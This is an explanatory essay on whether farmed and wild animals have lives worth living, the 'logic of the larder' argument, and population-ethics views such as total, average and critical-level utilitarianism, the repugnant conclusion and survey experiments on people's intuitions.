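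The average quality of life in the wild depends on whether one counts lives or days. If the 13 chicks die at three weeks on average and the two survivors live for three years, 87 per cent of the birds die young, but the survivors account for 89 per cent of the days lived. Most junglefowl could therefore have short lives that end badly, even though most of the days junglefowl live are spent as healthy adults.

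The experts surveyed by Bracke and colleagues gave wild junglefowl 7.7 out of 10, about twice the score of conventional broilers. They were probably thinking mainly of adults. Many explained their scores with features of housing, such as air quality and space, and wild birds scored almost 10 on most of these. Their lower overall score suggests that the experts made some allowance for predators and disease. A small backyard flock with good care and protection from predators scored 8.8, although the difference from the wild birds was not statistically significant.

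In the best conditions, a kept chicken may live at least as well as a wild one. But protection is rarely complete. Pasternack's family kept about a dozen backyard hens over the years and lost many of them to foxes. The study that Faunalytics describes also found large differences among wild animals, with chimpanzees near the top of its scale and fish and insects near the bottom. A wolf may live better than a stray dog, and a wild mouse may live worse than a pet mouse, so knowing whether an animal is wild or domestic is not enough to judge the quality of its life.

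### Weighing severe pain against mild pleasure

The estimates for chickens can show how much the judgment of a life depends on the weight given to severe pain. Suppose every waking hour without Hurtful or worse pain is mildly pleasant and counts as +1. This is generous, since some of those hours involve Annoying pain. The table shows the average value of a waking hour under three sets of weights, excluding Excruciating pain.

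| Hurtful and Disabling hours count as | Caged hen | Aviary hen | Conventional broiler | Slower-growing broiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and −3 | −0.3 | +0.5 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| −1 and −10 | −1.2 | +0.1 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| −2 and −30 | −3.3 | −0.7 | −2.6 | −0.3 |

The caged hen's life is bad in every row. A conventional breeding hen's life would be worse still, because she is hungry for thousands of hours. The good and bad in a conventional broiler's life balance only under the mildest weights, and including the harms missing from the estimates would probably make its life bad overall. Counting overlapping pains only once would make these lives look better, but it would change the result for the caged hen only if it removed a large share of her pain from the total.

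Aviary hens and slower-growing broilers are above zero in two rows and below zero in the third. *Farmed animals may have positive lives now or in a few decades?* similarly concludes that caged hens and conventional broilers have negative lives, while cage-free hens and broilers under reformed conditions could have positive or negative ones. More data on lameness or fractures would narrow the uncertainty for these birds, but could not settle how bad an hour of Disabling pain is compared with a pleasant hour.

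No similar estimates of time in pain exist for cattle or dogs. Healthy pet dogs and beef cattle on good pasture are the most likely to have lives worth living, although expert ratings for beef cattle range from neutral to clearly positive. The evidence is weaker for dairy cows. For free-roaming dogs, the judgment depends largely on how much weight one gives to the early deaths of puppies.

Even very brief pain could change some of these judgments if it is intense enough. If a second of Excruciating pain is 1,000 times as bad as a second of Hurtful pain, the 32 seconds of it in a conventional broiler's life count as about 9 hours of Hurtful pain, which makes little difference. If it is 100,000 times as bad, they count as 889 hours, more than the bird's waking life.

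## Deciding whether an animal benefits from being brought into existence

People who defend eating meat sometimes argue that farmed animals benefit from the demand for them, because they would never have lived without it. Henry Salt, an English writer who campaigned for vegetarianism, named this argument the "logic of the larder". It has three premises:

1. Without the demand for meat, eggs or milk, farmed animals would not exist.
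2. Their lives are worth living.
3. Giving an animal a life worth living benefits that animal.

If all three are true, the world's cattle have benefited from people's appetite for beef and milk. The second premise is probably true of many beef cattle on pasture and false of caged hens, so the argument can apply only to some farmed animals. Some people also conclude that the benefit justifies slaughter or harsh treatment, but that doesn't follow from the three premises.

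### Ritchie, Stephen and Salt

The philosopher D. G. Ritchie used the argument in *Natural Rights* (1895). He wrote that there would be no pigs if everyone in the world were Jewish, and asked whether a world of vegetarians would have any sheep or cattle, "well cared for, and guarded against starvation". In 1896 the essayist Leslie Stephen wrote that "the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon". *Can We Eat Animals Whose Existence Depends on It?* (Heikkinen 2025) also quotes Stephen's remark that the pig dies early but "makes a good bargain of it".

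Stephen's claim isn't literally true of any pig. A living pig gains nothing from further demand for bacon, and the pigs that will be bred to meet next year's demand don't exist yet, so they have no interests. Stephen presumably meant that a pig with a good life has reason to be glad of the demand that led a farmer to breed it.

Salt's fullest reply is *The Sanctity of Life* (1898), which he wrote against the surgeon Sir Henry Thompson. Thompson had argued that people who eat meat promote life by having animals bred, and that almost everyone accepts life as a precious possession. Salt objected to the word "accepts". Accepting something requires being able to refuse it, and a creature that does not exist can't refuse anything. An animal therefore can't have agreed to give the farmer its body in return for being born.

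Salt also argued that the comparison behind the bargain makes no sense. A living animal can be happy or unhappy, but an animal that never exists has no welfare to compare with that, so nobody can call existence an improvement. In a later version that Heikkinen quotes, he accepted that someone already alive may be glad to have lived. In *A Metaphysic of the Larder* (1923), he cited the Roman poet Lucretius, who asked what harm there would have been in never being born.

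Salt's other main objection was that the argument would excuse far too much. In an 1883 parliamentary debate on pigeon shooting, Sir Herbert Maxwell claimed that a blue rock pigeon would rather live and be shot at than not live at all. W. E. Forster replied that Parliament had to consider the pigeon once it existed, not before. Fox-hunters used the same defence as Maxwell, as did experimenters who bred guinea pigs.

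Salt then applied the argument to people. Slave-breeders, he wrote, had always pleaded that the people they bred owed them their lives. Parents could use the same plea to justify any cruelty to their children, and so could cannibals who bred their victims. He cited an old report of a people in Peru who fattened and ate the children of captive women, and argued that anyone who considers breeding lambs for food a kindness to the lambs must also consider this practice a kindness to the children.

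These cases show that something is wrong with the larder argument as a defence of how people treat animals, but not which step fails. Someone could accept that a child born into slavery has a life worth living, and that this life is good for the child, and still condemn the slaveholder. A defender of the argument could reply that humans have rights that animals lack. But as Heikkinen points out, anyone who can establish that difference hardly needs the larder argument, because the difference alone could justify eating meat.

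### Whether demand adds to the number of animals

The first premise is well supported if we consider only farmed animals. New Zealand had about 70 million sheep in 1982 and now has fewer than 25 million, largely because sheep farming became less profitable. In *The Diner's Defence* (2020), the philosopher Abelard Podgorski cites an estimate that each extra pound of meat a person eats raises production by 0.68 to 0.76 pounds. The increase is less than a pound because extra demand raises prices, so other people buy less.

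Farmers do not adjust production one chicken at a time, so a single purchase usually does not affect how many they raise. But if one purchase in 10,000 leads them to raise another 10,000 chickens, the expected effect of each purchase is one more chicken raised.

Farms also take land from wild animals. Matheny and Chan (2005) argue in *Human diets and animal welfare* that some farmed animals prevent a significant number of wild ones from existing. Cultivated land produces about 650 grams of plant carbon per square metre a year, compared with about 1,250 in temperate forest and 2,000 in tropical rainforest. People and livestock also eat much of what grows on farmland. Clearing a forest to grow feed therefore leaves much less food for wild animals, though the loss is smaller on former grassland, which is about as productive as cropland.

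The effect of meat production on the total number of animals depends on the kind of meat and which animals one counts. When Matheny and Chan counted only birds and mammals, chicken farming increased the total and other meat production reduced it. A rough calculation suggests why. A broiler eats about 4 kilograms in its life, so a hectare that yields 6 tonnes of feed a year can feed about 1,500 broilers a year, or about 170 at a time. That is probably more than the birds and mammals on a hectare of woodland. A hectare of pasture feeds only one or two cattle, which can easily be fewer than the mice, voles and birds they displace. If one also counts frogs, lizards and insects, chicken farming probably reduces the total too.

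The displaced animals count as a loss only if their lives would have been worth living. Someone who thinks most wild animals have bad lives could regard their displacement as a point in favour of eating meat. John and Sebo (2020), in *Consequentialism and Nonhuman Animals*, discuss a parallel argument that they call the "logic of the logger", which would allow people to exterminate wild animals with bad lives so that no more of them are born. They think both arguments give too little weight to indirect effects. For example, eating animals tends to encourage people to undervalue them.

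Matheny and Chan add that even if farming increased the number of good lives, the same resources could create many more in other ways. Small animals need more food for their weight, but the feed for one 500-kilogram cow would still support roughly 2,000 mice weighing about 20 grams each. If the purpose of buying beef were to create happy animals, breeding mice in comfortable conditions would probably achieve it better. Few people would consider this a good reason to breed mice, which suggests that most meat eaters do not treat creating happy animals as a goal.

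### Whether a life can be a benefit

In *Animal Liberation* (1975), the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer agreed with Salt that nobody can benefit a being that does not exist. He changed his mind while writing *Practical Ethics*, under the influence of Derek Parfit. Singer explains the difficulty in *Salt of the Earth* (1990), a review of a collection of Salt's writings. Suppose a couple know that any child they conceive will suffer terribly for six months and then die. If creating a child cannot benefit it, then creating a child should not be able to harm it either, and the couple would have no reason to avoid conceiving for the child's sake. Salt would surely have rejected that conclusion. But if a child's future misery counts against creating it, its future happiness should presumably count in favour.

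Singer admits that this has awkward results too. If the prospect of a happy life is a reason to create it, people might have a duty to have as many children as possible, even if the average person became worse off. He does not claim to have a solution.

One of Parfit's examples concerns a woman who can conceive either of two children, one of whom would have a severe disability but still a life worth living. Parfit thought it would be wrong for her to choose that child. Yet the child could not complain of being worse off, because the only alternative was never to exist. Parfit therefore thought there could be what philosophers call impersonal wrongs, acts that are wrong because they lead to a worse outcome, even if they are worse for nobody in particular.

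If good lives have impersonal value, a farmer who painlessly kills a happy hen and replaces her with an equally happy one has not reduced the amount of happiness in the world. Philosophers often call this version of the larder argument the replaceability argument. Zangwill (2021), in *Our Moral Duty to Eat Meat*, explains that Singer limits the argument to animals that are conscious but have no conception of themselves and no preferences about their own future. An animal that wants to go on living is not replaceable, because a new animal would not satisfy that desire.

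In *Killing Happy Animals* (2013), the philosopher Tatjana Višak argues that utilitarians need not accept replaceability, because creating an animal neither benefits nor harms it. Such views usually rest on the idea that a benefit is a difference between two levels of welfare. A hen that never exists has no level of welfare, not even 0, which is the level of a life in which good and bad exactly balance. On this reasoning, a hen whose life has a value of 20 has not gained 20 by being created. Heikkinen finds Višak's conclusion hard to believe, because some lives seem so bad that never existing would be better.

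The philosopher Jeff McMahan takes a position between Singer's and Višak's. He thinks causing an animal to exist can be good for it without making it better off than it would otherwise have been. Its life is good for it if the good in that life outweighs the bad, and judging this requires no comparison with non-existence. McMahan's account is probably the best way to understand the third premise, since it preserves Salt's point about comparison while allowing that a life of agony is bad for the animal. But it does not support Stephen's talk of a bargain, because a good bargain leaves someone better off than they would have been without it.

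Zangwill thinks the existence of happy sheep is simply a good state of affairs, as is the birth of a healthy baby, so the argument does not require existence to be good for the animal. This avoids Salt's problem about comparison, but it also changes the conclusion. If the world is better with more happy sheep in it, people may have a reason to breed sheep, but they are not necessarily doing any sheep a favour.

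### Why misery may count when happiness does not

Most people think it would be wrong to conceive a child who was certain to live in agony. Far fewer think that a couple who could have a happy child must have one for that child's sake. Philosophers call this pair of judgments the procreation asymmetry. Applied to farms, it means that the misery of caged hens is a reason not to breed them, while the happiness of cattle on good pasture is no reason to breed more. Farmers might still be permitted to breed the cattle, but people who refuse to eat beef would not wrong any animal by causing fewer to be bred.

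The asymmetry follows naturally from a person-affecting view of morality, which holds that an act is wrong only if it wrongs a particular individual. Heikkinen explains that someone who creates a miserable animal wrongs that animal, but no one is wronged when a happy animal isn't created.

The philosopher David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm. He thinks that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives someone. Never existing would then have an advantage over any life with some pain in it, and no disadvantage. Zangwill replies that the absence of pain is neutral, since the number 7 also feels no pain and there is nothing good about that.

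| View | Creating a miserable animal | Creating a happy animal |
|---|---|---|
| Singer's later view | Makes the world worse | Makes the world better |
| Višak | Neither harms nor benefits it | Neither harms nor benefits it |
| McMahan | Bad for the animal | Good for the animal |
| Procreation asymmetry | Counts against creating it | Does not count in favour |
| Benatar | Harms it | Also harms it |

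The asymmetry implies, surprisingly, that a few miserable lives can make it wrong to create a large population of mostly good ones. Suppose a farmer can breed 1,000 hens and expects 950 to have good lives and 50 to have miserable ones. If the good lives count for nothing, the farmer should not breed the flock, because only the 50 miserable lives count. The same reasoning would count against almost any future human generation. One possible reply is that good lives can make up for bad ones in the same population, even though they give no reason to create it. On this view, breeding the flock could be permissible but would not be a duty.

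Person-affecting views also have difficulty with choices that determine which individuals will exist. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Suppose that conventional broilers have lives barely worth living and that a farmer could raise a slower-growing breed instead. The slower-growing birds would suffer less, but they would be different birds. Raising the conventional broilers does not make them worse off, because they would not have existed if the farmer had switched breeds. On a strict person-affecting view, the farmer therefore wrongs nobody by raising the birds that suffer more.

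Podgorski largely accepts this result. He considers a choice between steaks from cattle with barely good lives and steaks from cattle with much better lives, and tentatively concludes that buying either is permissible. Heikkinen objects that the same reasoning would excuse a generation that did little about climate change. Different policies lead different people to meet and have children, so the people born into the damaged world would not otherwise have existed. On this reasoning, they could not complain if their lives were still worth living. Heikkinen thinks that defending meat does not justify accepting this conclusion.

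### Whether the benefit justifies killing

McMahan thinks that when the time comes to kill an animal, the good of having been brought into existence is irrelevant, and the question is whether the human interest in eating the animal outweighs its interest in continuing to live. He adds that if creating a life gave someone the right to end it, parents would have the right to kill their children. *Contingent Existence, Worthwhile Lives, and Humane Animal Slaughter* rejects the principle that a person may harm someone to whom they earlier gave a greater benefit, on the grounds that saving a stranger's life does not entitle the rescuer to rob the stranger afterwards.

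Podgorski asks readers to imagine a culture in which parents treat their first two children lovingly and have more only because they enjoy abusing them. They kill these later children once they are old enough to fight back. The later children have lives worth living and would not exist without the custom. Podgorski thinks they can still complain about every beating, because once a child is alive, its existence no longer depends on the next beating. Similarly, a pig's existence depends on the farmer's decision to breed its mother, but not on a later decision to keep it in a small cage or slaughter it.

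A farmer might answer that breeding pigs can't be separated from slaughtering them, since nobody could afford to breed pigs without selling their meat. This explains why the farmer breeds pigs only for slaughter, but it doesn't show that the slaughter is right. *Contingent Existence* gives the example of a landlord who refuses to repair dangerous housing and would sooner stop renting it out than pay for repairs. His tenants would otherwise be homeless, so they are better off than if he didn't rent to them, but he still wrongs them if he could make the repairs. The comparison is less convincing if a farmer cannot afford to spare the animals, but it still applies when a farmer refuses to make cheap improvements.

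Even if a hen benefits from being brought into existence, that benefit may do little to justify killing her. The farmer does not need her good life to justify a painless death if that death takes nothing of value from her, and if it does, having given her that life does not entitle him to end it. The benefit matters more to the decision to breed her, when she has no life to lose.

### Buying meat without harming an animal

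Podgorski uses the difference between breeding and killing to defend people who buy meat, though not the farmers who produce it. For the sake of argument, he grants that animals have the same moral status as humans and that death harms them just as much. A farmer can both let a pig exist and treat it well, but a shopper can affect only whether farmers breed more pigs, because the pork on sale comes from a pig that is already dead. If those future pigs have lives worth living, he argues, they have no complaint against the shopper, whose only other option would have left them unborn.

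Podgorski tests this with a human case. An infallible oracle tells a customer that buying a piece of chocolate will lead to the birth of a boy, Theodore. Theodore's family will abuse him and he will die young, but he will be glad to be alive. Podgorski thinks it is not wrong to buy the chocolate, although the family's abuse is plainly wrong. If Theodore were going to exist anyway and the purchase would only add to the abuse, buying the chocolate would be wrong.

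Heikkinen replies that many purchases do affect animals that already exist. Dairy cows first give birth at about two years old and may produce milk until they are between four and six, so farmers can respond to a rise in demand for milk by making living cows pregnant again. Breeding sows also live long enough for demand to increase the number of litters they have. If Podgorski is right, milk may be harder to defend than meat, which would be an odd result for vegetarians who eat cheese. The defence also leaves shoppers with possible duties to the pigs they helped bring into existence. Someone who was free to buy pork might still be obliged to vote for a ban on slaughter.

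In Heikkinen's strongest example, people breed children as kidney donors. The children live in a pleasant kindergarten, with periods of serious pain from unavoidable diseases, and die naturally at seven, after which surgeons use their kidneys to save other people. Their lives are worth living, nobody kills them, and nobody could have given them better lives. On Podgorski's principle, neither the people who run the kindergarten nor those who receive the kidneys have wronged the children. Most people would still find the practice appalling, so Heikkinen concludes that either the principle is false or creating others merely to use them is wrong for some other reason.

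On that second possibility, someone could think that existence benefits the children and still object to the purpose for which people created them. Podgorski allows for objections of this kind to eating meat, but thinks they are generally weaker than objections based on harm. The kidney case suggests that they can be very strong, at least for humans.

### Zangwill's duty to eat meat

Zangwill makes a much bolder claim than Podgorski. He argues that people have a duty to eat animals that have good lives, because the long practice of raising and eating them has benefited both people and the animals. He estimates that at least 5 per cent of meat production meets this condition and gives New Zealand's outdoor sheep as an example. He bases the duty on past benefits, much like a duty to care for elderly parents, so it doesn't require farmers to breed as many happy sheep as possible.

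Zangwill answers McMahan by imagining a sheep that can suddenly reason and speak and that pleads for its life. He thinks the sheep would be a selfish free rider, because it has benefited from a practice that can continue only if farmers slaughter sheep, and it now wants to escape its part. But the sheep never agreed to take part. Salt made the same point about Thompson's word "accepts". People sometimes owe a fair share to arrangements they never agreed to, such as taxes, but taxes do not normally require them to die.

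Kappes (2022), in *Feeding Trolls*, objects that Zangwill gives too little attention to the badness of killing and to better ways of keeping animals. If people owe sheep something for a shared history, they could meet that obligation by looking after the sheep until they die naturally. Few people would pay to do this for more than 20 million sheep, so there would probably be fewer sheep, with longer lives. Zangwill says the duty he proposes does not require the largest possible flock, so he cannot easily reject this alternative just because it would reduce the number of sheep. Kreutz (2022), in *Whatever It Is We Owe to Animals, It's Not to Eat*, also rejects the claim that past benefits create a duty to eat animals.

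Zangwill gives two reasons why his argument would not justify eating enslaved people. Humans have special rights because they can reflect on and revise their own thinking, and no human group depends for its existence on others eating its members. Kappes finds this response underdeveloped. The first reason depends on the same disputed difference in moral status that Podgorski tried not to rely on. The second is true now but would stop being true if someone bred people to be eaten.

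## Adding up lives in large and small populations

Population ethics is the study of how to rank outcomes that differ in how many individuals exist and how well they live. Whether the number of chickens matters morally depends on how we rank such outcomes. Two people could agree about every detail of a hen's life and still disagree about whether 20 billion such hens are better than 2 billion, because they add up lives in different ways.

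Suppose a planet can support either 100 billion kept individuals, each with a lifetime welfare of 1, or 8 billion free ones, each with a lifetime welfare of 10. Both welfare levels are above zero, so everyone in both populations has a life worth living, but the free individuals live much better. In this example, freedom counts only through its effect on welfare.

### The total, average and critical-level views

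On the total view, the better population is the one with more welfare in total:

value = number of individuals × average welfare

On the total view, the kept population is better because it is worth 100 billion units and the free one 80 billion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick saw that utilitarians should not aim for the highest average happiness. He thought that a larger population could be better even if its members were somewhat less happy, as long as the gain in numbers outweighed the loss. The main reason for the total view is that a good life seems to be a good thing, and more good things seem better than fewer. The view also makes the value of each life independent of how many others there are.

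On the total view, population size has no value of its own. If the welfare of the kept individuals fell from 1 to 0.8, the two populations would be equally good, and at 0.7 the free one would be better, by 80 billion to 70 billion. Keeping 120 billion individuals at 0.7 would make the kept population better again, with a total of 84 billion. But if welfare is below zero, each additional life lowers the total. At −0.1, 100 billion lives are worth −10 billion and 200 billion are worth −20 billion.

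On the average view, the better population is the one with the higher average welfare, regardless of size, so the free population is better, with an average of 10 compared with 1. A fairly natural argument for this view is that someone who had to live one life picked at random from either population would choose the free one. But the view also implies that a population of one hermit with a welfare of 11 is better than 8 billion individuals at 10.

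Critical-level views are variants of the total view in which a life improves the world only if its welfare is above some threshold, c:

value = number of individuals × (average welfare − c)

If c is 0.5, each kept individual contributes 0.5 and each free one 9.5. The kept population is then worth 50 billion and the free one 76 billion, which reverses the total view's ranking. The two are equal when 100 × (1 − c) = 8 × (10 − c), which gives c = 20/92, or about 0.22. At any higher threshold, the free population is worth more.

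People who hold critical-level views usually think that adding a life only just worth living does not improve the world, but they want each life to count independently of the others. In *Critical-Level Utilitarianism and the Population-Ethics Dilemma*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson include other animals as well as humans among those whose numbers people can now affect. But applying a single threshold to every species is awkward. If the threshold c is 2 and the happiest hen has a welfare of only 1, perhaps because her life is short and simple, then every hen makes the world worse, however happy she is.

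### Views that give extra numbers less and less weight

Some philosophers have looked for a compromise between the total and average views. On variable-value views, additional individuals count for less as the population grows. In *Population axiology*, a survey of the field, the philosopher Hilary Greaves gives the general form:

value = average welfare × g(number of individuals)

The function g rises with the number of individuals but flattens towards a ceiling. A simple choice is g(n) = nK/(n + K), where K is the ceiling. If K is 10 billion, the 100 billion kept individuals count as about 9.1 billion and the 8 billion free ones as about 4.4 billion. Multiplying these figures by each population's welfare level gives about 9.1 billion for the kept population and 44.4 billion for the free one. The kept population's value can't exceed 10 billion, however many individuals the keeper adds at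 a welfare of 1.

| View | 100 billion kept at 1 | 8 billion free at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 80 |
| Average | 1 | 10 |
| Critical level, c = 0.1 | 90 | 79.2 |
| Critical level, c = 0.5 | 50 | 76 |
| Variable value, K = 10 billion | 9.1 | 44.4 |

The result depends on K and on scale. The formula favours the kept population if K is above 360 billion. It also does so with 100,000 kept individuals and 8,000 free ones, because both numbers are far below the ceiling, where g barely flattens and the formula behaves like the total view. The same exchange of numbers for welfare is therefore an improvement on a small island but a loss on a planet. Someone might accept this, arguing that additional lives matter most when there are few, but it is hard to say at what population size the judgement should change.

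### The repugnant conclusion

On the total view, 100 billion lives at a welfare level of 1 (a total of 100 billion) are better than 8 billion at 10 (80 billion), and 11 trillion at 0.01 (110 billion) are better still. Derek Parfit named this kind of result the repugnant conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his version, for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger imaginable population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members have lives barely worth living.

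Rejecting the total view is not enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion, because other plausible assumptions also lead to it. If a world has 8 billion individuals with a welfare of 10 each, we can imagine adding 100 trillion with a welfare of 0.001 each, in a distant place where they affect nobody else. Their lives are worth living, so it seems adding them can't make the world worse. Greaves calls this assumption the mere addition principle. Total welfare is now 180 billion units.

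Next, compare that world with one in which the same number of individuals all have a welfare of 0.002. Total welfare rises to about 200 billion and is shared equally. A population with more welfare, equally shared, seems better than one of the same size with less welfare, unequally shared. If so, and if any two populations can be ranked consistently, the world in which everyone has 0.002 is better than the original world in which 8 billion had 10. This argument reaches the repugnant conclusion without assuming the total view.

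Parfit hoped someone would find a satisfactory theory, which he called Theory X. Since then, he and several other philosophers and economists have proved impossibility theorems, each showing that no ranking of populations can satisfy a certain list of attractive conditions. Greaves notes that every list includes avoiding the repugnant conclusion or something close to it. People can keep all the other conditions if they accept the conclusion, but otherwise they must give up at least one.

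### What it costs to avoid the conclusion

The average view avoids the repugnant conclusion by rejecting mere addition, but it has the odd implication that adding miserable lives can be better than adding lives worth living. Adding 100 billion individuals with a welfare of 1 to 8 billion with a welfare of 10 lowers the average to about 1.7, while adding 1 billion at −1 instead lowers it only to about 8.8. The average view therefore ranks the second outcome as better, which philosophers call the sadistic conclusion. If everyone is already miserable, adding more miserable lives can even count as an improvement. If a billion hens have a welfare of −10, adding another billion at −5 raises the average to −7.5, although the only change is that another billion hens suffer.

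The average also has to include every creature that ever lives, so whether to breed another flock could depend on how well the dinosaurs lived. Parfit made the same objection about having children. He thought the decision to have a child could not depend on research into the ancient Egyptians.

The average view can also lead to repugnant results. Spears and Budolfson argue in *Repugnant conclusions* that every candidate ranking of populations implies the repugnant conclusion in some form. This can happen when there is a large population that nobody's choice affects. Suppose a trillion animals with a welfare of 0 have already lived. Adding the 8 billion free individuals raises the overall average to 0.079, while adding the 100 billion kept ones instead raises it to 0.091. The average view then favours the kept population, as the total view does.

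Tarsney and Thomas show in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that this pattern is general. When the unaffected population is large enough, the average view ranks outcomes as a critical-level view does. The threshold is that population's average welfare, which is 0 in this case. If those trillion animals had a welfare of 0.5, the free population would rank higher again.

Critical-level views avoid Parfit's conclusion because lives below the threshold make a population worse, however many there are. They still imply a weaker version, in which an enormous population with lives just above the threshold is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Parfit (2016) thought this would be much less repugnant if lives at the threshold were reasonably good, as the philosopher John Broome supposes.

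But raising the threshold makes the sadistic conclusion worse. With c at 0.5, adding 100 billion individuals at 0.4 lowers the value of the world by 10 billion, while adding 5 billion at −1 lowers it by only 7.5 billion, so adding the miserable lives is better. With c at 5, adding even lives at 4 would lower the value of the world. Greaves describes this as a dilemma, because a low threshold leads to something close to the repugnant conclusion and a high one leads to a particularly troubling form of the sadistic conclusion.

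Some philosophers replace the threshold with a range. *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* discusses these critical-range views, on which adding a life whose welfare falls within the range makes the world neither better nor worse, nor exactly as good as before. One can apply such a view by calling one population better only if it is better at every threshold in the range. If the range runs from 0.1 to 0.5, the kept population is better at 0.1 and the free one is better at 0.5, so neither is better overall. This may be an honest answer, but it doesn't help someone who has to choose between them.

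Variable-value views limit the value of a huge population of barely good lives, but they usually share the average view's problems. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2022) prove that any such view that avoids the repugnant conclusion implies the sadistic conclusion, provided it meets a mild condition on how it treats very large populations.

The philosopher Theodore Sider devised geometrism, a view that avoids the repugnant conclusion and respects mere addition. It orders individuals with good lives from best off to worst off and gives each one a smaller weight than the one before. If each weight is the previous one divided by 1.1, two hens with welfare of 100 and 20 have a combined value of 100 + 20/1.1, or about 118. Two hens with welfare of 61 each have a combined value of about 116, so geometrism ranks them lower even though they have more welfare in total and share it equally. Sider did not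 recommend geometrism and meant only to show that such a view was possible.

Another view is that some lives are so good that no number of much poorer lives could outweigh them. Philosophers call this a lexical view because it ranks populations by their most important feature first, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter. The view is harder to defend when welfare falls gradually across a long series of populations, each with slightly lower welfare than the last but a thousand times as many members. At some point in the series, a tiny drop in welfare would have to outweigh any increase in numbers, and it is hard to see why it would happen at that point rather than another. The philosopher Larry Temkin instead questions whether A must be better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C. But if it need not be, a series of improvements could lead to something worse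 than the starting point.

Rozas (2024), in *Cómo no evitar la conclusión muy repugnante*, argues that lexical and critical-level views also fail to avoid the "very repugnant conclusion", in which the larger population includes many terrible lives as well as barely good ones. With a critical level of 0.5, the free population is worth 76 billion. Ten billion individuals in agony, at −10, are worth −105 billion, and 400 billion individuals at 1 are worth 200 billion. Together they are worth 95 billion, so this population counts as better than the free one. On some farms, similarly, a small number of animals lead dreadful lives so that many others can exist.

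People who hold person-affecting views object to adding up lives in any of these ways, because they regard creating happy individuals as neutral. Broome points out that "neutral" can't mean "equally good". If adding a hen with a welfare of 5 is as good as not adding her, and so is adding her with a welfare of 100, then adding her at 5 is as good as adding her at 100, which is clearly false.

A person-affecting theorist could say instead that populations with different members can't be compared. The kept individuals aren't the same ones as the free individuals, so this view can't rank the two populations in the example. But it also couldn't rank them if the kept individuals were in agony. Greaves concludes that some populations may be impossible to rank against each other, but that there can't be as many as this view implies.

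### Whether a theory has to avoid it

In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021), Zuber, Venkatesh and 27 other philosophers and economists agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. They do not endorse the conclusion or any particular theory, and they disagree about why a theory need not avoid it.

Some philosophers think that intuitions are unreliable about the repugnant conclusion, which holds that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with very good lives. Nobody can picture the difference between a trillion lives and a quadrillion, and people may underestimate the total value of many small benefits. They may also imagine themselves as members of both populations and prefer the more comfortable life. Finally, they may picture a life "barely worth living" as a bad one, although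 by definition its good outweighs its bad.

Others read the impossibility theorems as arguments for the conclusion. If every way of avoiding it means giving up something that seems at least as certain, perhaps the conclusion is true. Zuber and colleagues report that Parfit later called his original reasoning a mistake, since an implausible conclusion is not enough to refute a strong argument. But he kept looking for a way to avoid the conclusion.

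Another reason, a practical one, is that the conclusion requires populations of unlimited size, which no real choice offers. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, argue that rival theories agree about policy more often than people assume. This seems right for many choices, but the disagreement could matter in farming. Even at realistic population sizes, farmers already choose between large numbers of animals with poor lives and smaller numbers with better ones.

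Mistakes about large numbers also don't fully explain the intuition. Many people would prefer 8 individuals with a welfare of 10 each to 100 with a welfare of 1 each, and both populations are small enough to picture easily.

### Experiments on people's intuitions

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine online experiments with 5,776 participants, all recruited in the United States. Most of the experiments used a welfare scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the greatest bliss, with 0 as neutral. The questions were about people, not animals. For questions comparing large civilisations, the researchers stipulated that overpopulation and resource shortages would not be a problem.

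In one experiment, 789 participants compared populations that differed only in size. They preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, with an average answer of 5.12 on a scale where 4 was no preference and 7 was a strong preference for the larger population. For 10 billion versus 1 billion happy people, the average fell to 3.71, a slight preference for the smaller population. When the people were unhappy, participants preferred the smaller population at every size, and more strongly as the numbers grew.

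These results fit neither the total nor the average view. Someone who held the average view would have been indifferent throughout, and someone who held the total view would always have chosen more happy people. Several participants mentioned crowding in their comments, so some probably failed to set it aside.

In another experiment, 825 participants chose between populations with the same total happiness, such as 4,000 people at +60 and 6,000 at +40. They clearly preferred the smaller, happier population. Only about a third of those asked about happy populations could calculate the total correctly, but those who answered all the checks correctly showed the same preference.

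In the experiment closest to the example of kept and free populations, the two views conflicted. Each of the 461 participants compared 1,000 people at the most extreme level of happiness or unhappiness with a larger population at a milder level. Some saw happy populations and others unhappy ones. The researchers told some participants to answer quickly from intuition and others to think carefully. The table gives the results for happy populations on a scale from 1 (the smaller population is definitely better) to 7 (the larger population is definitely better).

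| Larger population | Its total compared with 1,000 people at +100 | Average answer, quick | Average answer, careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at +90 | 90 times | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 at +70 | 70 times | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 at +50 | 50 times | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million at +50 | 500 times | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion at +50 | 500,000 times | 2.91 | 3.55 |

Participants accepted a small drop in welfare in exchange for many more people, but even a billion people didn't make up for a drop to +50. They would very probably prefer 8 billion free individuals with a welfare of 10 over 100 billion kept ones with a welfare of 1, since the proportional loss of welfare is much larger and the gain in numbers much smaller. Caviola and colleagues think it likely that most people would also reject the repugnant conclusion, although they did not test lives that were barely worth living.

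The last experiment gives a reason to be careful with these intuitions. Some of its 482 participants compared a population of 1,000 people at −100 with a population of 2,000, half at −100 and half at −90. The larger population has a better average, but only because it adds 1,000 people in almost the worst suffering imaginable. Participants still tended to call it better. On a scale where 1 fully favours the better average and 7 the better total, the mean was 3.3 for those who answered quickly and 3.65 for those who thought carefully.

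When the researchers asked the same people in general terms whether it is good to add unhappy people who are less unhappy than the average, most leaned towards saying it is bad. Many participants therefore seem to have looked at the average without noticing what it implied. This weakens the case against the total view, since a similar habit may explain part of the resistance to large populations of mildly happy people. But participants who thought carefully still preferred 1,000 people at +100 to a billion at +50.

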